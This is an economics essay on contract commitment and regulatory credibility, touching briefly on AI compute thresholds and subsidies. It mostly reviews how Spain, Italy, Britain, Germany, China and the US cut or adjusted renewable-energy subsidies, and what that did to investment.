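Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, explain why it is often impractical to write a contract that states what will happen in every case. The parties may be unable to describe future circumstances precisely enough for a court to verify which of them has occurred. They can partly make up for this by including a way to revise the terms.

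In a subsidy contract for computing, a clause tied to a published chip price would be fairly easy to enforce. A clause that reduced payments as algorithms improved would be harder to enforce, because researchers disagree widely about how fast they are improving. A promise to keep a public data centre "at the frontier" is vaguer still.

When a contract has a gap, renegotiation can benefit both sides. Suppose a government pays an operator to supply a fixed amount of computing, and the contract requires a particular chip. Running those chips for the rest of the contract would cost 30, but buying and running newer ones would cost 18. If the government permits the switch in return for a payment cut of 6, both sides gain 6. If the government only cuts the payment by 6, it gains what the operator loses. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the operator would have agreed to the change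 while free to insist on the old terms.

Even a deal that benefits both sides can discourage effort if companies expect it. An operator who expects to hand over much of any saving has less reason to look for one. In a severe form of this problem, which economists call the ratchet effect, good performance leads to tougher terms later. Suppose an operator could spend 3 on an improvement that saves 2 a year. If the government cuts the subsidy by 2 after one year of lower costs, the operator recovers only 2 and won't make the improvement. If the terms are fixed for three years, it recovers 6.

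*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that sees a firm's total cost but not how much of it is due to the firm's natural efficiency and how much to its effort. The regulator pays the firm according to its cost in the first period, then sets new terms for the second based on what that cost suggests about the firm's efficiency. The paper proves that no first-period payment scheme will lead every type of firm to reveal how efficient it is. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses very little in the first period, because a small departure from its best choice has almost no effect on its payoff, and it gains noticeably more in the second. When many firms do this, the regulator learns little from their costs.

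If the regulator could commit, it would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole assume it can't commit, mainly because one administration can't bind the next.

The ratchet effect could also apply to compute thresholds. If a regulator lowered a threshold whenever a developer reported getting the same capability from less computing, developers would have a reason not to report these gains, and regulators depend heavily on developers' reports. But Laffont and Tirole note that in a related model by Bengt Holmström, an agent facing a competitive market tries to prove that it is efficient. AI developers want to impress investors and customers, so they would probably hide less than a regulated utility would.

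### Standards that firms expect to loosen

For standards, the government is often the party under pressure. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) uses American fuel-economy rules as an example. In 1975, Congress set standards for cars from 1978 onwards, to give manufacturers time to develop better models. In 1984 and 1985, manufacturers asked for relief for the following model years, and the government granted it only as those years began. By then it was too late to improve the cars, so without relief manufacturers would have had to comply by restricting which cars they sold, at a higher cost.

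A firm that foresees relief has less reason to prepare. In the last period of Kleit's model, let P be the probability the firm gives to relief, a the cost factor for early improvements and b the higher factor for late ones. The firm then makes this fraction of the early investment that would be best for society:

k = (1 − P)(a + b) / [a + (1 − P)b]

If late improvements cost twice as much as early ones and the firm thinks it has a 50% chance of relief, it makes 75% of the ideal investment. At an 80% chance, it makes 43%, and if relief is certain, it makes none. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, describe firms that hold back investment to force a regulator to drop a rule. They found that an emissions tax may not prevent this but that tradeable permits can, presumably because a firm that has invested can profit by selling permits to firms that have not.

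Kleit recognises that this logic, taken to its conclusion, wrongly implies that no such standard would ever hold. American carmakers complained about the pollution rules of the 1970s and won some delays, but they installed the equipment. Kleit argues that firms comply because they can't be sure the president can overrule the agency in charge, which prefers to enforce the rule because it answers to the congressional committee behind it. A president who can overrule the agency may also choose not to, since granting relief once leads firms to expect it again. A rule can therefore be more credible when the person most likely to relax it has limited control, which is one argument for delegating enforcement.

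Firms' predictions of hardship are a poor guide to whether relief is justified. A report for the California Air Resources Board found that carmakers typically opposed emission rules as too costly or technically infeasible, but that in most cases governments introduced the rules gradually or the effect on car prices was modest.

How much of this applies to AI depends on how long companies need to prepare. If a developer only has to test a model and file reports once it crosses a compute threshold, the government can easily enforce the rule even if the developer did nothing in advance. Relief is harder to refuse if compliance takes years, as it might when developers must protect a data centre against foreign intelligence services. Postponement also penalises companies that prepared on time, because they have already paid for work their slower competitors put off. Some companies may have learned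 this when the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026.

### When flexibility is worth more than commitment

A government that commits to fixed terms gives up the flexibility to change them later. In finance, a real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later, and it has value because waiting may bring useful information. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this idea to AI regulation. A regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve, so a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility lost by adopting it. Rinehart was arguing against passing AI bills, but the same reasoning favours keeping the power to change existing rules. Rinehart also concedes that the regulator's option creates regulatory uncertainty for companies.

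The two sides of this can be put in one inequality. Let q be the probability that the terms turn out to be wrong, L the loss from being stuck with them, and C the loss that arises because companies who fear a revision invest less or demand more. Flexibility is worth more than commitment if:

qL > C

If q = 0.5 and L = 40, for instance, flexibility is worth 20, so it is worthwhile as long as C, the loss caused by fear of revision, is less than 20. But C depends on what companies believe, which the government can influence but not set.

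There is a strong case for letting governments change a compute threshold that triggers testing, because the number goes out of date quickly and companies sink little money into complying. Once a data centre has been built, the better case is for keeping the terms its owner was promised. A fall in chip prices can help a government decide what to offer the next project, but it doesn't change what the owner of the finished one has already spent. If the old chips have become wasteful to run, the government and the owner can agree to replace them, and the government can still make the payments it promised.

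Flexibility over future projects may even include not announcing when a subsidy will end. In *Green Technology Investment*, Hagspiel, Kort and Wen compared a subsidy that ends at an announced level of technology costs with one that ends without warning. With an announcement, the firm tends to build just before the subsidy ends, which can be too early and too small. An unannounced end can therefore be better for society, especially when technological progress is hard to predict. In their model, however, the firm receives the whole subsidy when it invests, so the result does not justify cutting payments to projects already built.

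Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone could see when a government departed from them. They also proposed procedures that would let the rules change, but only slowly except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that Congress pass tax and monetary rules that took effect only after two years. That delay may suit tax rates, but a new compute threshold could be obsolete before it took effect.

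## What happened when governments cut renewable-energy payments already promised?

Between 2010 and 2014, Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic reduced payments they had promised to existing renewable-energy plants. Solar panels had become much cheaper, investors had built far more solar plants than the governments expected, and a recession had left less money for the payments. Investment in new plants fell sharply in these years. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from investors' loss of trust, because the same governments were also reducing support for new plants. Spain later built a lot of solar power again, but many of the new projects received no subsidies.

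### Spain's solar boom

In June 2007, Spain raised its feed-in tariff for solar plants of between 100 kilowatts and 10 megawatts (MW) by 82%, to about 42 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Smaller plants already received 44 cents. Owners would receive the tariff for as long as their plants operated. According to *A Cautionary Tale* (del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014), officials wanted investors to earn about 7% a year, but plants in the best locations earned between 10% and 15%.

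The government's target was 371 MW of solar capacity. Once Spain reached 85% of that, which it did almost at once, the government had a year to introduce a new tariff. In September 2007, officials published a draft with much lower payments, which took effect a year later. Building a solar plant took six to twelve months, so developers had time to finish under the old terms. Capacity rose from 544 MW at the end of 2007 to 3,116 MW when the new decree took effect in September 2008, more than eight times the target. Nagy and colleagues would predict this rush when a subsidy is about to close to newcomers but continue for those already receiving it. Two of the people del Río and Mir-Artigues interviewed disagreed with this explanation, saying the tariff was so high that many of these projects were under way before the draft appeared.

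Several other things made solar plants more profitable than officials had assumed. Panels were getting cheaper, and a weak dollar lowered the price of imports further. Some banks lent the whole cost of a plant, and investors were moving money out of a stagnating housing market. Developers also built groups of small plants side by side, known as "solar orchards", to collect the higher small-plant tariff at the lower cost of a large plant. The central government seems not to have known how much capacity was coming until about April 2008, because regional offices registered most plants and sometimes took weeks to pass on the figures.

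| Year | Solar subsidies | Solar share of Spanish electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | €194 million | 0.16% |
| 2008 | €991 million | 0.96% |
| 2009 | €2,634 million | 2.45% |
| 2010 | €2,654 million | 2.46% |

At the 2009 cost per megawatt, the 371 MW that the government had planned for would have cost roughly €300 million a year.

Spanish households didn't see this in their bills because successive governments had held electricity prices below the cost of supply. The shortfall built up as a debt, called the tariff deficit, which future consumers would have to repay. By the end of 2012 it exceeded €29 billion, about 3% of Spain's GDP. Solar subsidies from 2008 to 2012 came to about €11 billion, so they can't account for most of the deficit, which also included support for conventional power stations. But solar was the fastest-growing cost and supplied little electricity in return, so it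 was an obvious place to cut.

### How Spain reduced the payments

The September 2008 decree applied only to new plants. Spain first cut payments to existing plants in 2010, aiming to reduce the cost of the electricity system by €4.6 billion over three years, with half the savings coming from solar. For plants built under the 2007 terms, it replaced the lifetime tariff with one limited to 25 years. It then capped the annual output for which a plant could receive the tariff. For plants on the 2007 terms with fixed panels, the cap was the equivalent of 1,250 hours a year at full capacity. Owners could sell anything above that only at the market price.

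At 44 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plant in a sunny region producing the equivalent of 1,600 hours at full output a year would have earned €704 per kilowatt of capacity. Under the cap, it would have earned €550 for the first 1,250 hours and, at a market price of 5 cents, about €18 for the rest, a cut of 19%. In return, the government extended the tariff from 25 years to 28. At a discount rate of 7%, the three extra years add at most 5% to the value of a two-year-old plant's remaining payments. Two investors told del Río and Mir-Artigues that the cap reduced revenue by up to 30%, but they thought only a few developers had gone bankrupt.

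In January 2012, the government stopped all support for new renewable plants. A December 2012 law put a 7% levy on revenue from all electricity generation. Early in 2013, the government linked tariffs to core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, instead of the consumer price index, which was rising faster.

In July 2013, Spain abolished the tariffs and promised plants a "reasonable return" instead. Mahalingam and Reiner write in *Energy subsidies at times of economic crisis* that a plant's payment then depended on its age, its cost and the subsidies it had already collected. Wind farms from before 2004 lost all support. A decree of June 2014 set out the details. According to the IEA's *Royal Decree 413/2014 on electricity generation*, it covered plants that were receiving the old tariff in July 2013. The consultancy Afi explains that the formula starts from a theoretical investment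 cost for each type of plant and counts the return from the date the plant opened. The owner sells electricity at the market price and receives a supplement large enough to reach the target return over the plant's official lifetime.

Because the formula counts earnings from the plant's opening date, high past earnings reduce future payments. Suppose a plant cost 100, has an official life of 25 years, and has a target return of 7.398%, the rate Spain set for existing plants. It would need to earn 8.9 a year after running costs to reach that return. If it had already earned 14 a year for five years, which would have returned about 13% if continued for all 25, the formula would leave it only 6.0 a year for the remaining 20. The owner keeps the early income but in effect pays back the excess through lower income later.

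Owners also had no reason to expect any of these changes to be the last. Spain tried to settle the matter in 2019 by letting plants older than the July 2013 reform keep the 7.398% return until 2031. The general rate for 2020 to 2025 was 7.09%, according to Clifford Chance's *Rate of financial return Electricity* (2019). PV Tech's *Spain fights litigation over retroactive FiT cuts with more subsidies* reports that companies still pursuing legal claims over the earlier cuts, many of them in international arbitration, could not have the higher rate.

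### Cheaper panels and the fiscal crisis

Mahalingam and Reiner argue that Spain and Italy took on most of their obligations to renewable plants after the financial crisis had begun, because panel costs fell quickly while subsidies stayed high. The cost of solar equipment fell by about 70% between 2008 and 2012. Under a fixed tariff, each fall in cost raised the profit on new plants, so more people built them and the total subsidy bill grew. Meanwhile, the recession reduced tax revenue and electricity demand. Spain's economy shrank by 3.6% in 2009 and Italy's by 5.5%, and electricity demand in both countries was about 4% to 5% lower in 2012 than in 2007.

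This explanation fits Italy better than Spain, where developers had finished most of the expensive plants by September 2008, before the steepest fall in panel prices. Those who had borrowed to buy panels that summer still had to repay loans based on 2008 prices.

### Italy and the Czech Republic

Italy's boom came in 2011, when its solar capacity grew from under 4 gigawatts to over 12. The government had planned to lower the tariff at the end of 2010, but it let plants finished by the end of 2010 still get the old rate if developers connected them by June 2011. By 2012, Italian solar subsidies were two or three times those in Germany or France.

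Like Spain, Italy first cut support for new plants, and in August 2014 it passed a law changing the terms for existing solar plants too. The change covered plants larger than 200 kilowatts, according to PV Tech's *Italy's retroactive PV cuts are theft, claims Photon Energy*. Owners could choose among three ways of being paid less from 2015:

- payments over 24 years instead of 20, with each payment 17% to 25% lower depending on how many years the plant had left
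- a fixed cut for the rest of the 20 years, which the ministry had first proposed at 10% and then lowered to 8%, and which in the final law varied with the plant's size
- lower payments at first and higher ones later

The 24-year option keeps the total about the same but delays some of the money, which makes it worth less. A plant with 12 years left would receive 75% of its old payment for 16 years, which adds up to 12 full years of payments. At a discount rate of 7%, the owner would lose about 11% of the value of the remaining payments, slightly more than under an 8% cut. An owner with a low cost of borrowing would lose less. Letting owners choose therefore had some value, though they couldn't choose to keep their existing terms.

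In the same year, Italy did offer that choice to plants on an older tradable-certificate scheme. Their owners could keep their existing payments and give up new support at the same site for ten years afterwards, or accept lower payments for seven extra years.

The Czech Republic put a levy on solar income and, according to a list by the European Photovoltaic Industry Association (EPIA) in pv magazine's *EU solar industry calls for action against retroactive subsidy changes* (2012), removed the tax holiday for solar plants. A tax can reduce an owner's income as much as a lower tariff, even though the government still pays the promised tariff. In pv magazine's *Retrospective measures harming Europe's PV industry, says EPIA report* (2013), EPIA blamed Czech measures for bankruptcies and unpaid bank loans. EPIA represented the companies that had lost money, so its account is partisan.

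### Britain's change of inflation index

Britain has recently made a much smaller cut. Its Renewables Obligation supports over 30% of the country's electricity generation. The scheme closed to most new projects in 2017, but payments to existing ones will end between 2027 and 2037. Those payments used to rise each year with the retail prices index (RPI). To save money, the government proposed in October 2025 either to switch at once to the consumer prices index (CPI), which usually rises more slowly, or to freeze payments until they were back in line with CPI.

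In its final decision, *Renewables Obligation* (2026), the UK Government chose the immediate switch to CPI, starting in April 2026. It made the same change for the roughly 870,000 mostly household generators in a separate feed-in tariff scheme. According to *Renewables Obligation* from Ofgem, the energy regulator, the price that sets a certificate's value rises to £69.34 in the first year instead of £69.81, a difference of only 0.7%. The gap should stop growing around 2030, when statisticians plan to align RPI with a version of CPI. If the two indices stay 0.7 percentage points apart until then, payments will end up about 3% lower than under the old terms. The government expects to save £270 million a year at the peak in 2030, and about £600 million over ten years from the feed-in tariff.

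Almost all investors called the change from RPI to CPI retrospective. British policy had been to keep a project's support at a set level once it joined the scheme, and investors had built RPI into their loans and valuations. The government answered that payments were linked to inflation to protect projects from rising costs, and that linking them to CPI would still do this on average. It acknowledged some risk to investor confidence.

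The six largest listed renewable funds lost about £400 million in market value soon after the government published its proposals. Their shares rose when it rejected the freeze, according to the Association of Investment Companies' *"Disappointed" renewables funds rally as government opts for least damaging CPI switch*. Investors had feared something worse, so the rise doesn't show that they accepted the switch to CPI indexation. Mondaq's commentary *UK Government Confirms Switch To CPI Indexation For Renewable Subsidy Schemes* (2026) raised the suspicion that the government had proposed the freeze partly to make the switch look moderate. In April 2026 the government announced that it would raise its levy on electricity generators from 45% to 55% and offer existing generators optional fixed-price contracts, according to Mondaq's *Breaking The Link* (2026).

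### Were the original returns too high?

Spain defended its cuts by saying that solar owners were earning too much at the expense of electricity consumers. There is good evidence that owners were earning too much. Some plants earned up to twice the intended 7%, and the solar orchards collected a tariff meant for costlier systems. Some owners also faced accusations of falsifying opening dates to qualify for the 2007 tariff. Solar associations put the irregular capacity at about 600 MW, though by late 2011 officials had identified only 89 MW.

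The cap on hours reduced payments most for the sunniest plants, which were also likely to be the most profitable, while a plant that never produced for more than 1,250 hours lost nothing. But the cap targeted excess profits only roughly. Someone who bought a finished plant would have paid a price that reflected the generous tariff, so the original developer kept the extra profit and the buyer bore the cut. The 2013 formula had the same weakness, because it used a theoretical cost for each type of plant instead of what the current owner had paid.

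The argument about consumers is stronger for Italy, where renewable support cost about €9 billion a year and made up about 20% of the average electricity bill in 2012. In Spain, the government's own price controls had passed the cost to future consumers, and del Río and Mir-Artigues found no clear evidence of how the public felt. In Britain, the government argued that high energy bills hurt poor households most.

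But a government can lower bills without cutting payments to plants. In April 2026, Britain moved 75% of households' share of Renewables Obligation costs from electricity bills to general taxation, which saves households far more than the change of index. That option was harder for Spain, whose public debt had reached 85% of GDP by 2012. Del Río and Mir-Artigues conclude that there is no good way to manage such a crisis once it has begun. If a government cuts payments to existing plants, they recommend leaving owners enough to cover running and construction costs.

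### Investment after the cuts

In *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021), Sendstad and several co-authors studied the common kinds of support in the EU from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that retroactive changes reduced the later investment rate by about 45% for solar and 16% for onshore wind. They conclude that once a government creates mistrust, the effect is likely to last.

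Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares countries that made such changes with countries that did not:

Effect = (A1 − A0) − (B1 − B0)

A0 and A1 are investment before and after the cuts in countries that made them, and B0 and B1 are investment in other countries over the same periods. If investment fell from 100 to 40 where governments cut payments and from 100 to 85 where they didn't, the estimated effect would be −45. The other 15 points of the 60-point fall would count as the result of factors that affected both groups.

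This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all the countries equally, such as a Europe-wide recession or a worldwide fall in panel prices, and of fixed differences between them, such as how sunny they are. It can't by itself remove the influence of something that affected the countries making cuts more than the others at the time of the cuts. The recession was deeper in Spain and Italy than in much of Europe, and cheaper panels had a bigger effect where tariffs stayed high. Researchers can account for economic growth and tariff levels, but that helps less when a government cuts old and new payments within months of each other.

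The effect of cutting payments to existing plants is hard to separate from other causes. In Spain, new solar installations collapsed in 2009, after the cut for new plants but before any cut for existing ones. Employment in the industry fell from 41,700 in 2008 to 13,900 in 2009, so most of the job losses also came too early for the retroactive cuts to have caused them. In Italy, new wind capacity dropped from 1,266 MW in 2012 to 105 MW in 2014, but the law on existing solar plants passed only in August 2014. By then, large new wind farms had to compete in auctions for limited support. Spain's new wind capacity fell from 1,112 MW in 2012 to 28 MW in 2014, but new wind farms there could no longer get any subsidy.

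Investment would probably have fallen after the booms anyway. By 2009, Spain had about 93,000 MW of total generating capacity for a peak demand of about 44,000 MW. The estimate overstates the effect of broken promises if it doesn't fully allow for that decline, or if investors moved their money to countries in the comparison group. If the Spanish cuts made investors wary of every European government, investment fell in the comparison group too and the estimate is too low. Sendstad and colleagues give good evidence that investment fell further where governments changed terms retroactively, but a good part of the 45% may be due to causes other than lost trust.

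### Financing costs and recovery

Lost trust should also make borrowing more expensive. In the model presented in *Green investment under policy uncertainty and Bayesian learning*, investors who fear a retroactive cut prefer a lower tariff that they expect to last. The effect is harder to measure in actual interest rates, because Climate Policy Initiative (2016) found that financing costs depended as much on who was investing as on how investors judged risk, returns and policy. German support had gone mainly to small users of electricity and Spanish support to utilities, so a higher average financing cost in one country might have little to do with broken promises.

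In Britain, most respondents to the government's proposals predicted that the cost of capital would rise, but they didn't agree on how much. An increase of just 0.27 percentage points on £100 billion of new energy projects would cost £270 million a year, as much as the change of index saves at its peak.

Solar investment returned to Spain after several years with almost no construction. Developers began a second boom through government auctions, private contracts with companies, and sales on the open market, according to PV Tech's *Problems with Spanish solar's boom, bust and boom*. By then, many skilled workers had left for South America or Asia. By 2023, S&P Global reported, Spain had so much new solar power that daytime electricity prices sometimes fell close to zero. Sendstad and colleagues' data end in 2017, too early to include most of this recovery.

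The second boom is strong evidence that Spain had not put off solar investors for good, but weaker evidence that they trusted Spanish subsidies again. In *Merchant renewables*, Revuelta attributes the new projects to solar power becoming cheap enough to compete without support. Their owners still had to worry about taxes and market rules, but they weren't relying on the government to pay a tariff for 25 years.

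In 2013 Romania also cut the certificates that renewable plants received, and investment then stagnated for years. In 2023 the country added 496 MW of solar and 72 MW of wind, nearly ten times as much as in 2022, according to *Policy Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics in the Renewable Energy Sector* (Sandu, Vriscu and Shakir, 2025). But wholesale electricity cost about €180 per megawatt-hour that year, compared with €40 to €60 before 2020, and Romania had begun allowing private long-term contracts and receiving EU recovery money. A better test of lasting mistrust would compare the price investors ask for a new long-term promise from Spain or Romania with the price they ask from a similar government that has kept its promises.

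## Can subsidies fall with costs without breaking promises?

Subsidies can fall with costs if a government lowers only what it offers new projects. Germany did this for solar power, paying each existing plant the tariff it started with. But developers hurry to finish before each cut, and consumers go on paying for the early, expensive plants. Germany eventually replaced its large yearly cuts with small monthly ones, and then used auctions to set the price for bigger plants.

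### Germany's yearly cuts

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of April 2000 guaranteed solar plants 51 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. From 2002, the tariff for new plants fell by 5% a year, a reduction called degression. A plant that opened in 2002 therefore got about 48 cents, while one from 2000 still got 51. *Compulsive Policy Making* (Hoppmann et al., 2014) notes that later changes in the law did not alter existing plants' tariffs.

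The 5% was a guess about how fast costs would fall, and it was far too low. The price of a solar power system dropped from €4.30 per watt in 2008 to €2.05 at the end of 2011. Three cuts of 5% would have lowered the tariff by only 14% while the price of a system more than halved.

In 2009 Germany made the yearly cut in its solar tariff depend on how much capacity developers had installed. The idea was that a surge in installations would show the tariff had become too generous, so officials wouldn't need to know anyone's costs. But at first the formula could change the cut by at most one percentage point either way. Installations rose from 3,800 MW in 2009 to 7,400 MW in 2010, according to the German solar industry association, BSW-Solar (2012). The government made two extra cuts in 2010, of 10% and 3%, and strengthened the formula for 2011.

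Keeping the old promises was expensive. According to Hoppmann and colleagues, by 2011 consumers were paying €6.8 billion a year more for solar electricity than it was worth on the wholesale market.

### The rush before each cut

The 2011 formula strongly rewarded developers for finishing plants in December. It allowed a tariff cut in July if installations from March to May, multiplied by four, exceeded 3,500 MW. Installations fell short, partly because developers had hurried to finish plants before the previous cut, so there was no July cut, pv magazine reported. Panel prices kept falling while the tariff stayed the same.

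The next cut, due on 1 January 2012, was 15% because developers had installed about 5,200 MW in the twelve months to September 2011, according to pv magazine's *Germany releases updated PV installation figures* (2011). Developers knew the size of the cut about three months ahead. They installed 3,350 MW from January to September and about 7,500 MW over the whole year, so more than half of the year's capacity arrived in the last three months. The government blamed this on the foreseeable cut in the explanation of its 2012 Bundestag bill.

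The owner of a plant that would have earned €1,000 a year if it opened in December would have received €850 a year if it opened in January, a loss of €3,000 over 20 years. A 1% cut would have cost the owner €200 over the same period.

The economist Thilo Grau found the same pattern before every cut from 2009. His model of weekly installations, in *Responsive Adjustment of Feed-in Tariffs to Dynamic PV Technology Development*, assumes that developers build more when profits are higher, accept lower profits each year, and speed up before a cut. It reproduces the actual peaks in the last week before the tariff fell. Grau used the model to compare the designs that German parties had proposed in 2011. The design in force performed worst because it reacted too slowly to falling prices. Fixed quarterly cuts did better but would have required officials to predict prices. Frequent cuts that responded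 to installations did best.

Leepa and Unfried (2013), in *Effects of a cut-off in feed-in tariffs on photovoltaic capacity*, also found that tariff cuts temporarily sped up installation and did not prevent over-investment. In their simulations, other designs, including a tariff that followed panel prices, could have come closer to the government's target and cost consumers less. Both studies criticise the older formula, which made large, infrequent cuts, so their findings support the monthly formula Germany introduced in 2012.

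### The monthly formula

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (2012), a committee report on the bill, sets out the formula. The tariff for new plants falls by 1% a month if installations stay within a target corridor, and by a larger or smaller amount if they don't. The final law set the corridor at 2,500 to 3,500 MW a year, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Vermittlungsausschusses* (2012).

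| Installations at a yearly rate | Monthly cut for new plants | Total cut if it lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7,500 MW | 2.8% | 29% |
| 6,500–7,500 MW | 2.5% | 26% |
| 5,500–6,500 MW | 2.2% | 23% |
| 4,500–5,500 MW | 1.8% | 20% |
| 3,500–4,500 MW | 1.4% | 16% |
| 2,500–3,500 MW | 1.0% | 11% |
| 2,000–2,500 MW | 0.75% | 9% |
| 1,500–2,000 MW | 0.5% | 6% |
| 1,000–1,500 MW | None | None |
| Under 1,000 MW | None, and the tariff rises 1.5% each quarter | 6% rise |

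The Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator, made the first adjustment in autumn 2012. Developers had installed 1,850 MW from July to September, according to pv magazine's *Germany* (2012). The calculation then went as follows:

1. Convert to a yearly rate: 1,850 × 4 = 7,400 MW.
2. Subtract the top of the corridor: 7,400 − 3,500 = 3,900 MW.
3. Find the surcharge: an excess of 3,000 to 4,000 MW adds 1.5 percentage points.
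4. Add the basic cut: 1.0% + 1.5% = 2.5% a month for November, December and January.

The tariff for small rooftop plants was 18.36 cents in October. BSW-Solar's *EEG-Vergütungssätze für PV-Anlagen* (2012) lists the rates that followed as 17.90 cents in November, 17.45 in December and 17.02 in January. An owner who connected a plant in October kept 18.36 cents for 20 years, while one who waited until January got 7% less.

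Solar installations fell from 7,600 MW in 2012 to 3,300 MW in 2013, according to PV Tech's *German cabinet approves controversial energy reforms*. The 2013 figure was inside the corridor, but the monthly formula was not solely responsible, because the 2012 law had also cut tariffs sharply before the formula took over. *Can designs inspired by control theory keep deployment policies effective and cost-efficient* (Nuñez-Jimenez, Knoeri and colleagues, 2020) notes that Germany missed its solar targets in later years.

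Part of the trouble may have been that, after a transition period, the formula used total installations over the previous twelve months. Suppose developers install 2,000 MW in each of three quarters and then only 400 MW in the fourth. The yearly total is 6,400 MW, so the tariff keeps falling by 2.2% a month, although the cut would be 0.5% based on the latest quarter alone. A formula based on volume also responds the same way whether building has slowed because panels cost more or because the best roofs already have them.

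Nuñez-Jimenez and colleagues tested a different approach, borrowed from the controllers that engineers use to hold a machine at a set speed. Each month, the tariff changes according to the gap e between the target and the result:

Change in tariff = P·e + I·(sum of past gaps) + D·(latest change in e)

The constants P, I and D determine how strongly the tariff responds to each part. The gap can be in installations, subsidy costs or investors' profits. The researchers simulated the decisions of about 21,000 households and firms, each standing for a thousand real ones, from 2000 to 2016. Their designs followed the targets more closely than Germany's actual policy and cost less. But they fitted the simulation to the same German history. A design based on profits also needs reliable figures for plant costs, which governments usually lack.

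### The price of a 20-year promise

Owners may value a long-term subsidy at less than it costs the government. Von Ditfurth and Rausch (2025), in *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?*, found that German homeowners and landlords heavily discounted future payments. At a discount rate of 15%, for example, €100 a year for 20 years is worth €626 to the owner but costs €1,488 to a government that borrows at 3%. An upfront grant could persuade the owner for much less and would leave no later payments for the government to cut.

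Germany's 2012 law also promised to end subsidies for new solar plants once total supported capacity passed 52,000 MW. By May 2020 capacity was close to the limit. A market research firm forecast that the limit would cut the next year's investment in small solar plants and home batteries from €1.4 billion to €450 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's solar energy cap endangers investments worth one billion euros*. The government had already said it would remove the limit, and parliament did so that summer. This reversal fits Dixit and Pindyck's doubt that anyone would believe a threat to end a subsidy permanently.

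### Auctions

In an auction, the government announces how much capacity it wants, developers bid the price they need, and the government accepts the lowest bids until it has enough. Each winner keeps its price for the length of the contract, so a fall in costs lowers prices in the next round without affecting earlier winners.

Germany began auctioning support for large ground-mounted solar plants in 2015. The economist Gessner compared cost changes at these plants with those at plants outside the auctions, and found that the auctions made support significantly more cost-effective. Cheaper panels were still the main reason prices fell. Nuñez-Jimenez and colleagues consider auctions less suitable for newer technologies and for small installations such as home batteries, where a household would have to prepare a bid for a single roof.

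Developers also have a reason to bid too low in auctions. Suppose a plant will cost either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and the developer finds out only after winning. A developer that has to build needs payments worth 100 to break even. If it can abandon the project for a penalty of 5, it can bid 95 and still break even on average, because it earns 5 if the cost is 90 and loses only the penalty if the cost is 110. The government believes it has saved 5, but it has an even chance of getting no plant. A penalty of 10 would remove this advantage, though requiring a large deposit to cover the penalty also keeps out small firms.

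In July 2023, the Swedish company Vattenfall stopped work on Norfolk Boreas, a British offshore wind farm that had won a contract a year earlier, because costs had risen by as much as 40%. In September, no offshore wind developer bid in Britain's next auction. The government had set a maximum price of £44 per megawatt-hour, in 2012 prices, which developers considered too low. It raised the maximum to £73 for the following round. A maximum price is itself an official cost estimate, so an auction that has one can still fail if officials get costs wrong. *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector* (Gerarden, Reguant and Xu, 2024) also reports cancelled projects and auctions with too few bids elsewhere in Europe, at a time of high interest rates and rising equipment costs.

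### China's notice of 31 May 2018

On 31 May 2018, China changed its terms for new solar plants with almost no warning. It had been lowering tariffs in steps because panels kept getting cheaper than officials expected, and this cut was only 0.05 yuan per kilowatt-hour. It brought the tariff for solar farms in the sunniest regions to 0.50 yuan, down from 0.90, according to figures collected by Hagspiel and colleagues. The bigger shock was that the government immediately stopped approving new subsidised solar farms and limited subsidised small-scale solar to 10 gigawatts (GW) for the year.

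Plants already in operation kept their tariffs, but a developer with a half-finished rooftop project could lose its subsidy. China installed about 53 GW of solar in 2017, 44 GW in 2018 and 30 GW in 2019. But Gerarden and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers lowered their prices when orders fell, which made unsubsidised plants more attractive, and that by 2023 the country was adding more than 217 GW a year.

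When China has announced subsidy cuts in advance, developers have rushed to finish projects before the deadline. Its offshore wind capacity jumped in 2021, the last year of the national tariff. The approaching deadline probably caused the jump, although Gerarden and colleagues describe it as happening "despite" the tariff's end. In February 2025, the government announced that new plants connected from June would have to sell at market prices, with provincial auctions for limited price support. Developers connected about 93 GW of solar in May and about 14 GW in June.

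### The US law of July 2025

The United States gave developers more time when it cut support for wind and solar. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had offered tax credits for projects that began construction into the 2030s. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on 4 July 2025, ended the credits years earlier but let completed projects keep theirs. A project that began construction by 4 July 2026 could still get the full credit, generally if its owner finished it within four calendar years after the year construction began. A project that started later has to be in service by the end of 2027.

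Developers then had to know what counted as beginning construction. For years they had been able to qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost, for instance by buying equipment and storing it in a warehouse. In August 2025 the Treasury withdrew that option for all but small solar projects, so other projects had to begin physical work. The law's deadline stayed the same, but some developers had less time to meet it than they had thought.

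This design rewards starting construction early more than finishing early. A developer who began in the first half of 2026 can finish as late as 2030, so the number of plants completed in 2026 or 2027 is a poor measure of the harm to investment. The number of projects started after July 2026 is a better measure, though it will look low partly because developers started projects earlier than they otherwise would have. Cheap panels may not make up for the lost subsidy. Melliger and Chappin (2021), in *Ending Subsidies Slows the Growth of Wind and Solar Power*, built investors' stated preferences into a model and found that ending support could slow growth even as prices fell.

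### Notice, cost data and protected projects

| Change | What the government could observe | Notice | Unfinished projects that kept the old terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, January 2012 | Yearly installations | About three months | None |
| Germany, November 2012 | Monthly installations | One day for the exact rate, months for the formula | None |
| China, May 2018 | Tariff costs and installations | None | Few |
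| United States, July 2025 | Market prices and projects under way | One year to start building | Those started by 4 July 2026 |

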